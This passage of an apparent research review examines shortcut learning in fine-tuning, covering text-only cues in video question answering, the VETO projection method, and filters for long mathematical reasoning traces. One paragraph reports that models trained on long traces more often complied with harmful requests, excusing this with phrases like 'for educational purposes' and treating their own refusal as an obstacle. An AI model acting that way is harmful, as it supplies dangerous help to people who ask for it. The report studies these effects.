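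Current video tests have similar problems. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and answer options from six video tests without the videos. It scored 6 to 28 percentage points above chance on all six. In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 multiple-choice video tests. On 35 of them, methods given no video frames came within five points of a strong model's accuracy with the video. This was true of 19% of the tests released up to 2024 and 34% of the newer ones, perhaps because questions are now written with the help of language models, which leaves recurring patterns in them.

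### Filtering out what a model can guess

A common remedy is blind filtering, which removes questions that a model can answer without the picture or video. Shin, Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* that a model could still learn a shortcut from the remaining questions.

Shin and colleagues made their questions from Something-Something v2 (SSv2), a collection of short clips that mostly show people handling objects. Each clip has one of 174 action templates, such as "Pushing [X] from left to right". They sorted 47 of these templates into 16 families. The templates in a family involve the same objects and differ only in what happens over time, so the wording should give no good reason to prefer one. For a clip of someone pushing a cup, the options might be pushing it from left to right, pushing it from right to left, and pulling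 it in either direction.

Eight of the families have only two templates, such as "Opening [X]" and "Closing [X]". For these, Shin and colleagues added templates from related actions to make four options.

They then had the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answer every question three times without the video, with the options in a new order each time. They removed the questions it got right all three times, about a tenth of the total, which left 56,922 for training and 8,016 for testing. On the remaining test questions, the base model got 19.3% right from the text alone, compared with 25.7% for random guessing.

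SFT on the filtered questions raised accuracy with the video from 49.1% to 89.6%, but accuracy without the video also rose, from 19.3% to 49.8%. Accuracy without the video was far above chance even after one pass through the data or with a training set of only 1,000 questions. The same thing happened in six other video models, and accuracy without the video rose by at least 20 points in all seven.

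Shin and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model on Perception Test, which has different videos and freely written questions. The model's text-only accuracy rose from 21.3% to 38.3%, while its accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%.

### Why the filter left something to learn

Blind filtering targets only the shortcuts a model already uses, so fine-tuning can still teach it new ones. If the base model in the example of 200 invented word problems has not learned to link "altogether" with addition and guesses instead, it will be right three times in a row on about one problem in eight in each cell of the table. The filter then leaves about 175 problems, and "altogether" still goes with addition in 90% of the problems that contain it.

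In the real experiment, the base model's text-only accuracy before filtering was at most about 28%, barely above chance, even assuming it always answered the removed test questions correctly. The filter could therefore remove very little of what a model might learn from the text.

Shin and colleagues do not identify the regularity that the model learned. One possibility is that it learned to reject the options they added to the two-template families, since those options are never correct. These families supply 3,433 of the 8,016 test questions. A model that learned only this, and guessed otherwise, would score about 36%, which would account for a little under half of the rise above chance. Shuffling the options on every pass made almost no difference, as expected if the cue is in the wording.

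Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a partial-input test that can detect such cues. They train a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions, score it on the remaining fifth, and repeat with a different fifth held out until they have scored it on every question.

This check reveals differences between tests on which an untrained text-only model scores about the same. On the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of rooms in videos, the model scored 25.5% before training and 39.1% after. On MMStar, a set of picture questions that its designers had already screened for questions answerable without the picture, it rose from 24.2% to 29.5%. The VSI-Bench questions come from templates, and more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video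 model on 10,000 new questions from the same templates, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

Hand-written filters for each type of question, based on statistics of the answers, removed 54% of VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned model's score fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without the video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing as many questions at random left it unchanged. An automatic filter modelled on AFLite widened the gap to 14.1–14.7 points. Filters that target patterns a model could learn can therefore work better than random removal, but these discarded about half the test and still left some guessable questions.

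### A case where blind filtering helped

Blind filtering may be more useful when a model can guess many of the answers. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave GPT-5-mini only the text of 263,071 picture and video questions from a widely used training set. The model answered 31% correctly, sometimes from general knowledge. One question asked what a person relied on for support while descending a cliff, and the answer was a rope.

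After the questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly were removed, RL training on the rest raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on three video tests from 57.2% to 59.5%, with 64 frames per video. Video-R1, which started from the same base model but was trained on the unfiltered questions, scored 53.3%.

The filter may not account for all of this 6.2-point difference. Video-R1's developers also prepared data for a round of SFT before RL, and an SFT version of the base model scored 55.1%, lower than the base model. A comparison with a random subset of the training data would have been fairer. The scores also don't measure how well the filtered model answers without the video, so they don't conflict with the finding that a text shortcut can form after filtering.

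### How much of the rise is a return to chance

Shin and colleagues' filter selects test questions that the base model tends to get wrong, so a model that changes its guesses for any reason will probably score higher on them. Qwen3-VL-8B, which was not used in the filtering, got 30.0% of the same SSv2 questions right from the text alone, without fine-tuning.

Perception Test questions have three options (*An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, 2025), so random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy. The next table splits each rise in text-only accuracy into the part below chance and the part above it.

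| Test | Before SFT | Chance | After SFT | Return to chance | Rise above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSv2 | 19.3% | 25.7% | 49.8% | 6.4 points | 24.1 points |
| Perception Test | 21.3% | 33.3% | 38.3% | 12.0 points | 5.0 points |

Most of the rise on SSv2 is a real gain from the text. On Perception Test, 12 of the 17 points only bring the model back to chance, and the other five may not come from a useful cue. The base model's answer is wrong for 78.7% of these questions. A model that avoided that answer and picked one of the other two at random would be right on half of those, or 39.4% of the total, slightly more often than the fine-tuned model. On SSv2, the same strategy would give about 27%. Text-only scores on the unfiltered questions would show whether the shortcut carried over, but Shin and colleagues report scores only for the filtered questions.

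The model's confidence is better evidence of harm. The entropy of its probabilities for the answer options is highest when all the options are equally likely. Without the video, entropy on Perception Test was about 82% of its maximum for the base model and 33% after SFT. Fine-tuning had made the model much more certain of answers that were wrong about six times in ten.

### Keeping the update away from the text

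Shin and colleagues' method, VETO (Video-Evidence Training via Orthogonal projection), restricts how fine-tuning can change the network instead of filtering the data further.

Many steps in the network multiply a list of numbers h, the input to that step, by a matrix of weights W. A common way to fine-tune a model cheaply, called LoRA, leaves W alone and learns a small correction made of two narrow matrices, B and A. The step then computes (W + BA)h. VETO limits this correction as follows:

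1. Give the base model 400 training questions without their videos or correct answers, and record the inputs h at each of these steps.
2. Compute C = (1/n) Σ hhᵀ, where n is the number of recorded inputs. The eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues are the directions in which text-only inputs are largest. Keep enough of them to cover 95% of the inputs' total squared length, and put them in the columns of a matrix U.
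3. Form the matrix P = I − UUᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. Multiplying by P removes the part of an input that lies along the text directions.
4. After every training update, replace A with AP.

If an input u lies entirely within the text directions, then Pu = 0 and

(W + BAP)u = Wu.

In words, fine-tuning cannot change how that step of the network responds to such an input.

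Suppose, for example, that h has only two numbers and that the second is always zero when there is no video, so the text direction is the first number. Suppose also that an ordinary update adds three times the first number plus four times the second to the output. The projection removes the first term and keeps the second. For the text-only input (2, 0), the ordinary update would add 6, but the projected one adds nothing. If the video changes the input to (2, 5), the projected update adds 20.

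In real inputs, the separation is only partial. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an average of 250 out of 3,584 directions cover 95% of the text-only inputs. When the video is present, those directions still cover 88% of the inputs at the text positions. The model can learn from the remaining 12% and from the inputs at the video positions.

### Results on familiar and shifted tests

The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on SSv2 in percent. Reweighting here means giving less weight to questions that a text-only model already answers confidently.

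| Training | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 19.3 |
| SFT | 89.6 | 49.8 |
| SFT with reweighting | 83.4 | 32.6 |
| SFT, random directions blocked | 89.6 | 49.6 |
| SFT, text directions removed once at the end | 82.4 | 21.6 |
| VETO | 89.2 | 25.3 |

With VETO, text-only accuracy was close to chance, and accuracy with the video fell by only 0.4 points. The model evidently did not need the text shortcut to do well on SSv2. Blocking an equal number of random directions had no such effect, so the choice of directions matters. Removing the text directions only after training lowered accuracy by seven points, because the model had already learned to use them.

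A stricter version of VETO, which blocks enough directions to cover 99% of the text-only inputs, lowered text-only accuracy to 20.4%. This is below chance on these questions, which more likely means that the model has kept the base model's wrong guesses, and that is no improvement. Shin and colleagues instead count the drop as further suppression of the shortcut.

In all seven video models, which have about 2 to 32 billion parameters, VETO raised accuracy nearly as much as SFT with the video and much less without it. On NExT-QA and STAR, two datasets with freely written questions, SFT raised text-only accuracy by 8.1 and 11.6 points, while VETO raised it by 1.3 points on each. With the video, the two methods were within half a point of each other. Added options that are never correct therefore can't fully explain text shortcuts, though some of these rises may again be a return to chance.

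Shin and colleagues then ran the SSv2-trained models on six other video tests, again after blind filtering. The first three columns of figures show accuracy with the video, in percent, and the last two show the rise in text-only accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Base model | SFT | VETO | Text-only rise, SFT | Text-only rise, VETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 61.1 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 17.0 | 4.9 |
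| Vinoground | 55.9 | 63.5 | 66.9 | 13.5 | 7.7 |
| AoTBench | 41.3 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 10.9 | 5.6 |
| MVBench | 58.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| TVBench | 42.4 | 44.3 | 46.4 | 7.6 | 3.0 |
| TempCompass | 64.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

VETO did better than SFT with the video on all six, by 1.5 to 3.4 points. The selection of questions is unlikely to explain this advantage and, if anything, should work against VETO, which keeps more of the base model's wrong guesses. Part of the advantage could come from restricting the update in any way. Blocking random directions raised accuracy on Perception Test from 61.1% to 62.1%, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

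The table also shows that SFT taught the model something useful about videos despite the shortcut. The model improved on four of the six tests, including by almost 12 points on AoTBench, but gained nothing on Perception Test.

### What the projection gives up

VETO adds only about 6% to the training time, but Shin and colleagues acknowledge that, within the directions it blocks, it prevents a model from learning valid uses of text as well as the shortcut. In one SSv2 family, the question is whether an object falls "like a rock" or "like a feather or paper", and the object's name is a good reason to favour one answer. VETO preserves what the base model has already learned about falling objects but makes it harder to learn more from the wording. The effect might be worse for a model that has to learn the vocabulary of a specialist field.

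The small loss of accuracy on SSv2 is weak evidence that the loss is small in general, because most of SSv2's families were designed to make the text uninformative. A better test would use questions that require new knowledge about words as well as attention to the video.

VETO also does nothing about shortcuts in the video itself. On 51 of the tests that Song and colleagues audited, models given the frames in random order kept a median of 96% of their accuracy, so they could answer most of the questions without knowing the order of events. Models may also guess an answer from a familiar scene without following the action.

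Pairs like those in the balanced VQA dataset can counter both kinds of shortcut. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) describes a training method that pairs videos with similar scenes but different events or outcomes, and processes both videos in the same update. Minimal Video Pairs, a test described in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), has 55,000 questions, each with two nearly identical videos that require different answers. The best models of 2025 scored 40.2% on it, compared with 92.9% for people and 25% for random guessing.

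## Long mathematical solutions: what carries over and what to filter out

Leaving out the video shows how much of an answer a model can guess from the text, but a mathematical solution of several thousand tokens is harder to separate into parts. In such a solution, a reasoning model tries an approach, writes "Wait", checks a result, abandons the approach and starts again. A model fine-tuned on many of these solutions may learn to search and check, or only to write long answers containing "Wait". Tests on other subjects help distinguish these outcomes, because phrases typical of mathematical solutions should be of little use for writing a computer program.

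### Eight passes through 20,480 solutions

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B write solutions to mathematics problems and kept 20,480 whose final answers a program had confirmed. Each solution has a long exploratory part followed by a tidy summary. They fine-tuned base models, which have had no training in following instructions, on these solutions, then tested the models on mathematics, code, science and general instructions.

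Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B for eight passes through the data. After the first pass, it had improved greatly at mathematics, but its gains in code and science were limited and it had become worse at following instructions. Over the full run, scores on the other subjects typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above their starting point. Stopping early would therefore have suggested that the training did not carry over, and results like those after the first pass have supported the claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises.

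Responses grew sharply longer early in training, when scores were lowest, and then became shorter. Early versions of the model kept exploring unproductive paths, while later ones checked their work more and reached correct answers in fewer tokens. Ren and colleagues infer that a model learns the look of reasoning before it learns the procedure. The limit of 32,768 tokens per response may also explain part of the early fall in scores, because a model that reaches the limit before finishing gives no answer.

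*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a temporary fall in performance. It shows mathematically that when contexts are short, more training on written steps can at first make a model worse at long problems, before it learns to reason correctly.

Training repeatedly on a small set of solutions also worked better than training once on a larger set. After eight passes through 2,500 solutions, Qwen3-14B scored 61.7% on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 hard problems, and 59.9% on graduate-level science questions. After one pass through 20,000 solutions, with the same number of updates, it scored 48.0% and 46.8% on the same tests. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that test scores depend on what a model can solve before it memorises the solutions. Scores dropped broadly only when Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate,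 did not lower it during training, and made sixteen passes.

### What a toy arithmetic game taught

To find out which part of the data mattered, Ren and colleagues trained the same models on three other datasets of about the same size. The first was the original data without the exploratory parts. The second had the same problems with short human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection, some of which skipped steps. The third had long solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. To make 38 from 4, 7 and 10, a player might try 4 × 10 − 7 = 33, go back, and find 4 × 7 + 10. The table gives Qwen3-14B's scores in percent.

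| Training data | AIME 2024 | Code | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Verified long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is the best evidence here that something other than the surface features of mathematical solutions carried over. The game has no geometry or algebra and none of the usual wording of competition problems, yet training on it nearly tripled the AIME score. Its solutions, like good mathematical work, involve breaking a problem up, testing an idea and going back when it fails.

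This does not prove that the model learned the habit from Countdown. It may already have been able to search and backtrack, and training on long solutions may only have made it do so more often. The game hardly helped InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was worse at reasoning to begin with, raising its AIME score only from 1.7% to 2.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that a model needs enough prior knowledge to reuse such procedures elsewhere.

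Training on NuminaMath lowered the code score from 37.5% to 20.4%, while training on the verified long solutions raised it to 55.1%. Those two datasets differ in length as well as quality, so a fairer comparison is with training on the summaries, which gave 40.3%. Instruction-following also fell after training on NuminaMath, so the model may have become worse at producing a program in the requested form, much as the Sokoban models stopped using new names for the moves.

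Ren and colleagues attribute the fall to the low quality of the NuminaMath solutions. But people wrote those solutions, while a model wrote the summaries, and that difference alone could matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct solutions written by people, and attributes this to the texts' distribution rather than their correctness. NuminaMath's missing steps and its human style could both have contributed to the fall.

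### Small models and long answers

Ren and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same 20,480 solutions. The 14-billion-parameter model improved across subjects, and the 8-billion and 4-billion models improved less. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test, including mathematics. It also kept writing long responses after the largest model's responses had become shorter.

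They describe the small model as imitating verbosity without the reasoning behind it. In this report's terms, it learned a surface regularity of the solutions, their length, and little else of use. Length alone is weak evidence for this, because a model that can't find the answer also tends to keep trying. Together with the poor scores, though, length gives developers a warning sign that is easy to check. If responses are still very long late in training, the model has probably not got past the early stage.

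After training on the long solutions, models also complied with harmful requests much more often. They would begin with a warning, justify answering with phrases such as "for educational purposes", and then supply the details. Such self-justification appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, compared with 31.0% after training on the summaries and 6.3% before fine-tuning. Both datasets had the same problems and final solutions, so the exploratory text must account for most of the difference between them. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one.

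### Filtering out solutions that keep changing direction

Verified solutions can differ a great deal in what models learn from them. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) collected about 500,000 mathematics problems with correct solutions by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They trained four models on each set of solutions. All four did better with the gpt-oss solutions, by an average over five mathematics tests that ranged from 4.8 points for Qwen2.5-32B to 21 points for Llama3.1-8B.

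The training loss suggested the opposite, settling at about 0.2–0.3 on DeepSeek's solutions and 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. DeepSeek's solutions contain more routine tokens, such as the 5 in "3 + 2 = 5", which are easy to predict and lower the average. The losses were much closer on words that mark a turn in the argument.

To compare the reasoning itself, Li and colleagues had a language model classify every step in a sample of solutions. New proposals made up 33.3% of DeepSeek's steps and 22.5% of gpt-oss's. DeepSeek also followed one proposal directly with another in 53% of cases, compared with 34% for gpt-oss, so it often abandoned an idea before working it out. Models trained on its solutions did the same and sometimes returned to an idea they had already rejected.

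Much of this exploration seems unnecessary. When Li and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the steps from every solution and trained new models, those trained on gpt-oss's solutions did clearly worse, while those trained on DeepSeek's lost little and improved on a few tests. Other work suggests that complete solutions contain material a model doesn't need to learn from. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) found that models learned more from the beginning and end of a solution together than from an equally long stretch of either alone. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) describes correct solutions that continue after giving enough support for the answer.

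Classifying the steps of 500,000 solutions would have cost too much, so the filter uses a rough substitute:

1. Split each of DeepSeek's solutions into steps.
2. Count the steps containing a word that signals a new direction, such as "Perhaps", "Another" or "Alternatively".
3. Divide by the total number of steps.
4. Remove the solutions with the highest shares and train on the rest for as many updates as before.

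Another version of the filter compares the two solutions to each problem. If DeepSeek took 200 steps and gpt-oss took 80, the score is (200 − 80)/200 = 0.6. The filter removes the solutions with the highest scores.

The next table gives average percent accuracy on the five mathematics tests. The last three columns each come from training on 80% of the solutions, so the amount of data is the same across them.

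| Model and output limit | All solutions | Fewest branching steps | Most branching steps | Longest solutions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 32,000 tokens | 57.4 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 32,000 tokens | 49.5 | 51.2 | 49.0 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 96,000 tokens | 54.9 | 58.0 | 54.5 | 48.4 |

The keyword filter raised scores by an average of 1.9 points across all nine combinations of model, limit and amount removed. The largest average gain for a single combination was 3.6 points, for Qwen2.5-7B tested at the higher limit with only a tenth of the solutions removed. The gains at the higher limit show that the filter does more than help a model finish within the limit.

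Removing the longest solutions instead lowered every average, by as much as 6.5 points. The longest solutions probably belong to the hardest problems, and a model trained without those problems has less to learn from. Length was therefore a poor criterion for discarding solutions, even though overlong answers are a sign of trouble in a trained model. The two filters removed almost entirely different solutions.

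Li and colleagues showed that the filter raises scores, but not that it removes a shortcut. Frequent branching is wasteful, but it doesn't help a model guess the answer. All five tests were in mathematics, so they don't show whether the filter helps in other subjects. Discarding a solution also removes its problem from the training data, so the filter changes the mixture of problems too. The version that compares two solutions to the same problem is less open to this objection, and it raised the averages by 0.2 to 3.0 points.

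### PURE: catching solutions written backwards from the answer

Some written solutions themselves contain a shortcut. Developers usually have a strong model attempt each problem many times and keep only the attempts with the right answer, so problems it never solves drop out of the data. *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) recovers these problems by showing the strong model the answer.

For hard problems, HEAL puts the reference answer in the prompt from the start. For the hardest, it takes a failed attempt and finds the point in the first third where the model's uncertainty jumps most, then goes back one step and has the model continue from there with the answer in view. The danger is that the model will work backwards from the answer. An extreme example from the paper reads "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36".

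PURE is the part of HEAL that looks for such solutions. For each step sₜ of a solution to problem q with the right answer a, it computes

Rₜ = PPL(sₜ | q, earlier steps) / [NLL(a | q, steps up to t) + 0.01].

PPL is the perplexity of the step, a measure of how surprising the strong model finds it. NLL is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer once it has read the step. The ratio is therefore high when a step is surprising and the answer is nearly certain after it. Zhang and colleagues use it as follows:

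1. Split the solution at blank lines and ignore the last two steps, where the answer ought to be certain.
2. Compute the ratio for every other step.
3. Score the solution by its highest peak.
4. Discard the fifth of the solutions with the highest scores.

If a step has a perplexity of 2 and the right answer's probability afterwards is still only 5%, its ratio is 2/3.01, or about 0.7. With a perplexity of 6 and a probability of 95%, the ratio is 6/0.061, or about 98.

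PURE is meant to catch answers that become certain suddenly, but its formula measures only how certain the answer is after a step, not how much the step changed that certainty. A solution may legitimately derive the answer halfway through and then check it. During the check, the answer might have a probability of 99.9%, so a step with an ordinary perplexity of 1.5 would get a ratio of about 136, higher than that of the suspicious step above. Long solutions often contain such checks, and ignoring only the last two steps won't always prevent them from being flagged.

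Even so, the filter removed more bad solutions than good ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read 30 solutions from each of several groups and judge the reasoning without regard to the final answer. In the table, "problematic" covers shortcuts and other invalid reasoning.

| Group of 30 solutions | Shortcuts | Problematic in total |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the answer | 0 | 1 |
| Answer in the prompt, before PURE | 2 | 5 |
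| Answer in the prompt, after PURE | 1 | 2 |
| Repaired attempts, before PURE | 4 | 8 |
| Repaired attempts, after PURE | 1 | 3 |
| Discarded by PURE | 10 | 17 |

The drop from four shortcuts to one in samples of 30 could be chance, but the ten shortcuts among the discarded solutions are harder to explain that way. If the samples are representative, PURE caught roughly 60–70% of the problematic solutions, and 13 of every 30 solutions it discarded were acceptable. Zhang and colleagues describe PURE as a heuristic, not a check of each step.

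Without PURE, the score of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on AIME 2024 fell from 53.96% to 42.08%, and its average over five tests fell by 4.8 points. Dropping either of HEAL's other two components, the repairs or the gradual introduction of harder problems, lowered the AIME score by about as much. A comparison with discarding a random fifth of the solutions would have shown how much of PURE's benefit comes from its choice of which solutions to discard.

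PURE raises scores and removes shortcuts from the training data, at least as judged by another model. These results don't establish whether it also removes a shortcut from the trained model. A model that has learned to write towards a known answer has no such answer at test time, so the habit would show up mainly as unsupported guesses. Counting those guesses in models trained with and without PURE would directly test whether PURE reduces the habit.

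### SART: scoring examples by how they change the model

*Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SART, a method that measures how each example would change the model, rather than reading its solution. SART uses the example's gradient g, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that describes how the example's loss responds to small changes in the parameters. Training uses this gradient to update the model. SART also needs a validation set of examples on which the shortcut fails. Let v be the average gradient on that set.

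SART computes two quantities for each training example:

- alignment, A = g·v / (‖g‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 if the example and the validation set call for the same update, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed;
- concentration, C, the share of the example's token-by-token gradient that comes from the final answer and not from the steps before it.

Low alignment suggests that the example teaches something that doesn't carry over, and high concentration suggests that the model is learning what to answer without learning why. With the settings that Cao and colleagues chose, the combined score is

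S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, C − 0.5),

and the example's weight in training is exp(−3S). An example with A = −0.1 and C = 0.8 has S = 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 and a weight of about 0.12. If A is at least 0.3 and C at most 0.5, the example keeps its full weight.

SART also changes the updates themselves. When C is above 0.5, it halves the part of the gradient that comes from the answer. When A is below 0.3, it replaces g with

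g − (g·v / ‖v‖²) v,

which removes the part of g that lies along v. This makes sense if A is negative, because the example is then pulling against the validation set. If A is 0.2, however, the example is pulling slightly in the right direction, and the formula removes exactly that helpful part.

The tests used three small artificial tasks with planted shortcuts. In one, the task is to determine whether a + b is at least 10, and the shortcut is to check only whether a is at least 5. For a = 7 and b = 1, the shortcut gives yes, but the right answer is no. Each task had 2,000 training examples, of which 70% followed the shortcut rule and 30% the true one.

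On cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, a model with 3.2 million parameters averaged 19.4% accuracy across the tasks when trained normally and 87.9% when trained with SART. Reweighting alone gave 40.1%, and changing the updates alone gave 40.5%. Removing the examples that the model soon answered with high confidence gave 54.6%. This filter identified the shortcut examples slightly better than SART did, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.69 against 0.64, so SART's advantage must come from what it does with the examples after scoring them.

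This is a direct demonstration that a method can remove a known shortcut, which neither the branching filter nor PURE has. It comes with several reservations:

- The 500 validation examples all followed the true rule, so SART had access to clean data. None of the eleven methods in the comparison simply added those examples to the training set.
- If the shortcut rule supplied the labels for 70% of the training data, as the description suggests, some of those labels were wrong. SART would then have been detecting wrong answers as well as shortcuts.
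- The paper's comparison of settings gives 74.2% for what appear to be the same settings that produced 87.9%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

SART also probably would not work unchanged on long solutions. Suppose a solution has 10,000 tokens, 10 of them in the final answer, and each answer token has a gradient 100 times as large as that of any other token. The concentration would be 1,000/10,990, or about 9%, well below the 50% threshold. For solutions like those Ren and colleagues used, SART would therefore depend almost entirely on the alignment score, and someone would have to find validation problems free of the shortcut without knowing what the shortcut is.

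### When the filter has a surface bias

Another popular filter keeps the solutions to which the model being trained already assigns the highest probability, on the theory that they suit what it can learn. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that this favours solutions with long steps, regardless of their quality.

The cause is the first word of each step. After a line break, a solution could continue in many ways, so "But" or "Wait" is hard to predict, while the rest of the sentence is easier. If f is the average log probability of the first tokens, r that of all the others, and Z the number of steps divided by the number of tokens, then the average for the whole solution is

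Zf + (1 − Z)r.

With f = −6 and r = −0.3, a solution with ten tokens per step averages −0.87, and one with sixty tokens per step averages about −0.40. The filter scores the second as far more natural, although its tokens are no easier to predict at the same position in a step. Wang and colleagues give two real steps that both begin "But again". The one with 8 tokens averages −2.15, and the one with 67 tokens averages −0.41.

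They collected twenty solutions to each of 800 problems, five from each of four models, and used each of four measures of this kind to select five per problem. All four tended to select solutions with longer steps, which in practice meant that most of the selected solutions came from the same model.

Wang and colleagues tried two corrections. One excludes the first token of every step from the average. The other keeps those tokens but uses linear regression to estimate how much Z affects the score, then subtracts that effect. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2024 after training on the chosen solutions. The uncorrected method, the better of the two they compared, scores each step using only the question and the last few steps.

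| Model | Uncorrected | First tokens dropped | Regression, highest scores | Regression, lowest scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.2 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 34.2 | 41.7 | 45.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61.7 | 69.2 | 71.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5 | 24.2 | 28.3 | 25.0 |

Across both datasets, the corrections raised average accuracy by 6.28 and 9.08 points. The last column shows the results of choosing the solutions that the corrected measure ranks lowest. Surprisingly, these still beat the uncorrected choice for every model, and did so on the other three mathematics tests as well. Most of the gain therefore comes from removing the bias, and comparatively little from preferring probable solutions. Drawing more evenly on all four source models may also have helped, independently of step length.

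The corrections removed a surface bias in how the filter selected solutions, since the chosen and rejected ones ended up with similar step lengths. The experiments don't show, however, that a trained model relied on step length for its answers.

PURE probably has a related bias, because it also uses the average probability of a step. The perplexities of the two steps beginning "But again" are about 8.6 and 1.5. With equal certainty about the answer, PURE would give the short step nearly six times the score of the long one, so a solution written in short steps would be more likely to end up in the discarded fifth. The branching filter depends more obviously on surface wording, since it counts a few words such as "Perhaps" and can miss a change of direction that doesn't use them.

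### Wrong solutions that seemed to help

All these filters start from solutions with correct answers, or add to them. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, questioned that starting point. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from a mathematics collection and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then trained two copies of each of five models, one only on solutions whose answers matched the reference and the other only on solutions whose answers did not. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

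| Trained on | Tested on | Matching answers | Non-matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Mathematics | General reasoning | 51.4 | 66.2 |
| Mathematics | Planning and medicine | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| MMLU | General reasoning | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | Mathematics | 50.4 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | Planning and medicine | 57.3 | 58.0 |

Across the five models, training on the "wrong" mathematics solutions instead of the correct ones raised general reasoning scores by 12.0 points on average, and planning and medicine scores by 4.1.

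Tian and colleagues explain that a wrong solution often contains much valid reasoning. In one of their examples, a model uses a graph of distance travelled to find a car's average speed over five hours. It reads each unit on the axis as 40 miles instead of 20, so it answers 64 miles per hour instead of 32, but the rest of its reasoning is sound. They also argue that mistakes are more varied than correct solutions, so a model can't fit them as quickly by learning one pattern.

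The paper's own error analysis undermines its most striking result. Gemini 2.5 Pro was used to assign a cause to each solution whose answer did not match the reference. It attributed 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics mismatches (71%) to faults in the evaluation, where either the reference answer was incorrect or the program had failed to read a correct answer. If Gemini was right, most of the "wrong" solutions were correct, and the experiment mainly compared two kinds of correct solution.

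The non-matching solutions may have done so much better because they taught the model to handle more answer formats, since a program is most likely to misread answers in an unusual format. This is a guess, but it fits the results for Qwen2.5-7B, where the largest gap, 21 points, was on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. Mathematics solutions with numerical answers are poor preparation for that test. The two kinds of solutions may also have covered different problems, since a model fails more often on hard or badly worded ones.

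The MMLU solutions are a better test of whether mistakes help, because Gemini attributed only 23% of their mismatches to the evaluation and 47% to faulty logic. Here the wrong solutions had a much smaller advantage, averaging 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on planning and medicine. The two largest models showed no advantage on mathematics.

Even the solutions that were actually wrong did little harm. Xie and colleagues similarly found that models improved at truth-teller puzzles despite faulty steps in their worked solutions. A later study, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), repeated the comparison with other source models and newer tests, and found that training on solutions with incorrect answers remained competitive. The models trained on correct and on incorrect solutions were also much more similar internally to each other than to the model before training. Both seem to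 have learned mostly from the style of reasoning, which the two kinds of solution share.

Tian and colleagues propose keeping every solution and adjusting its weight during training. If Δ is the fall in a solution's loss since the previous pass, its weight is

w = α [1 − σ(βΔ)],

where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and α and β are constants. A solution on which the model is making little progress gets more weight, and one that it is learning quickly gets less. For Qwen2.5-7B trained on the mixed mathematics solutions, this raised the mathematics average from 52.7% to 55.2% and general reasoning from 65.6% to 67.3%.

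In principle, such weights could work against a shortcut, because models tend to learn examples that fit an easy rule quickly. The weights would also favour solutions that are hard to learn because they make no sense. Tian and colleagues did not plant a shortcut in their data, so their evidence, like that for the branching filter, is a rise in scores.

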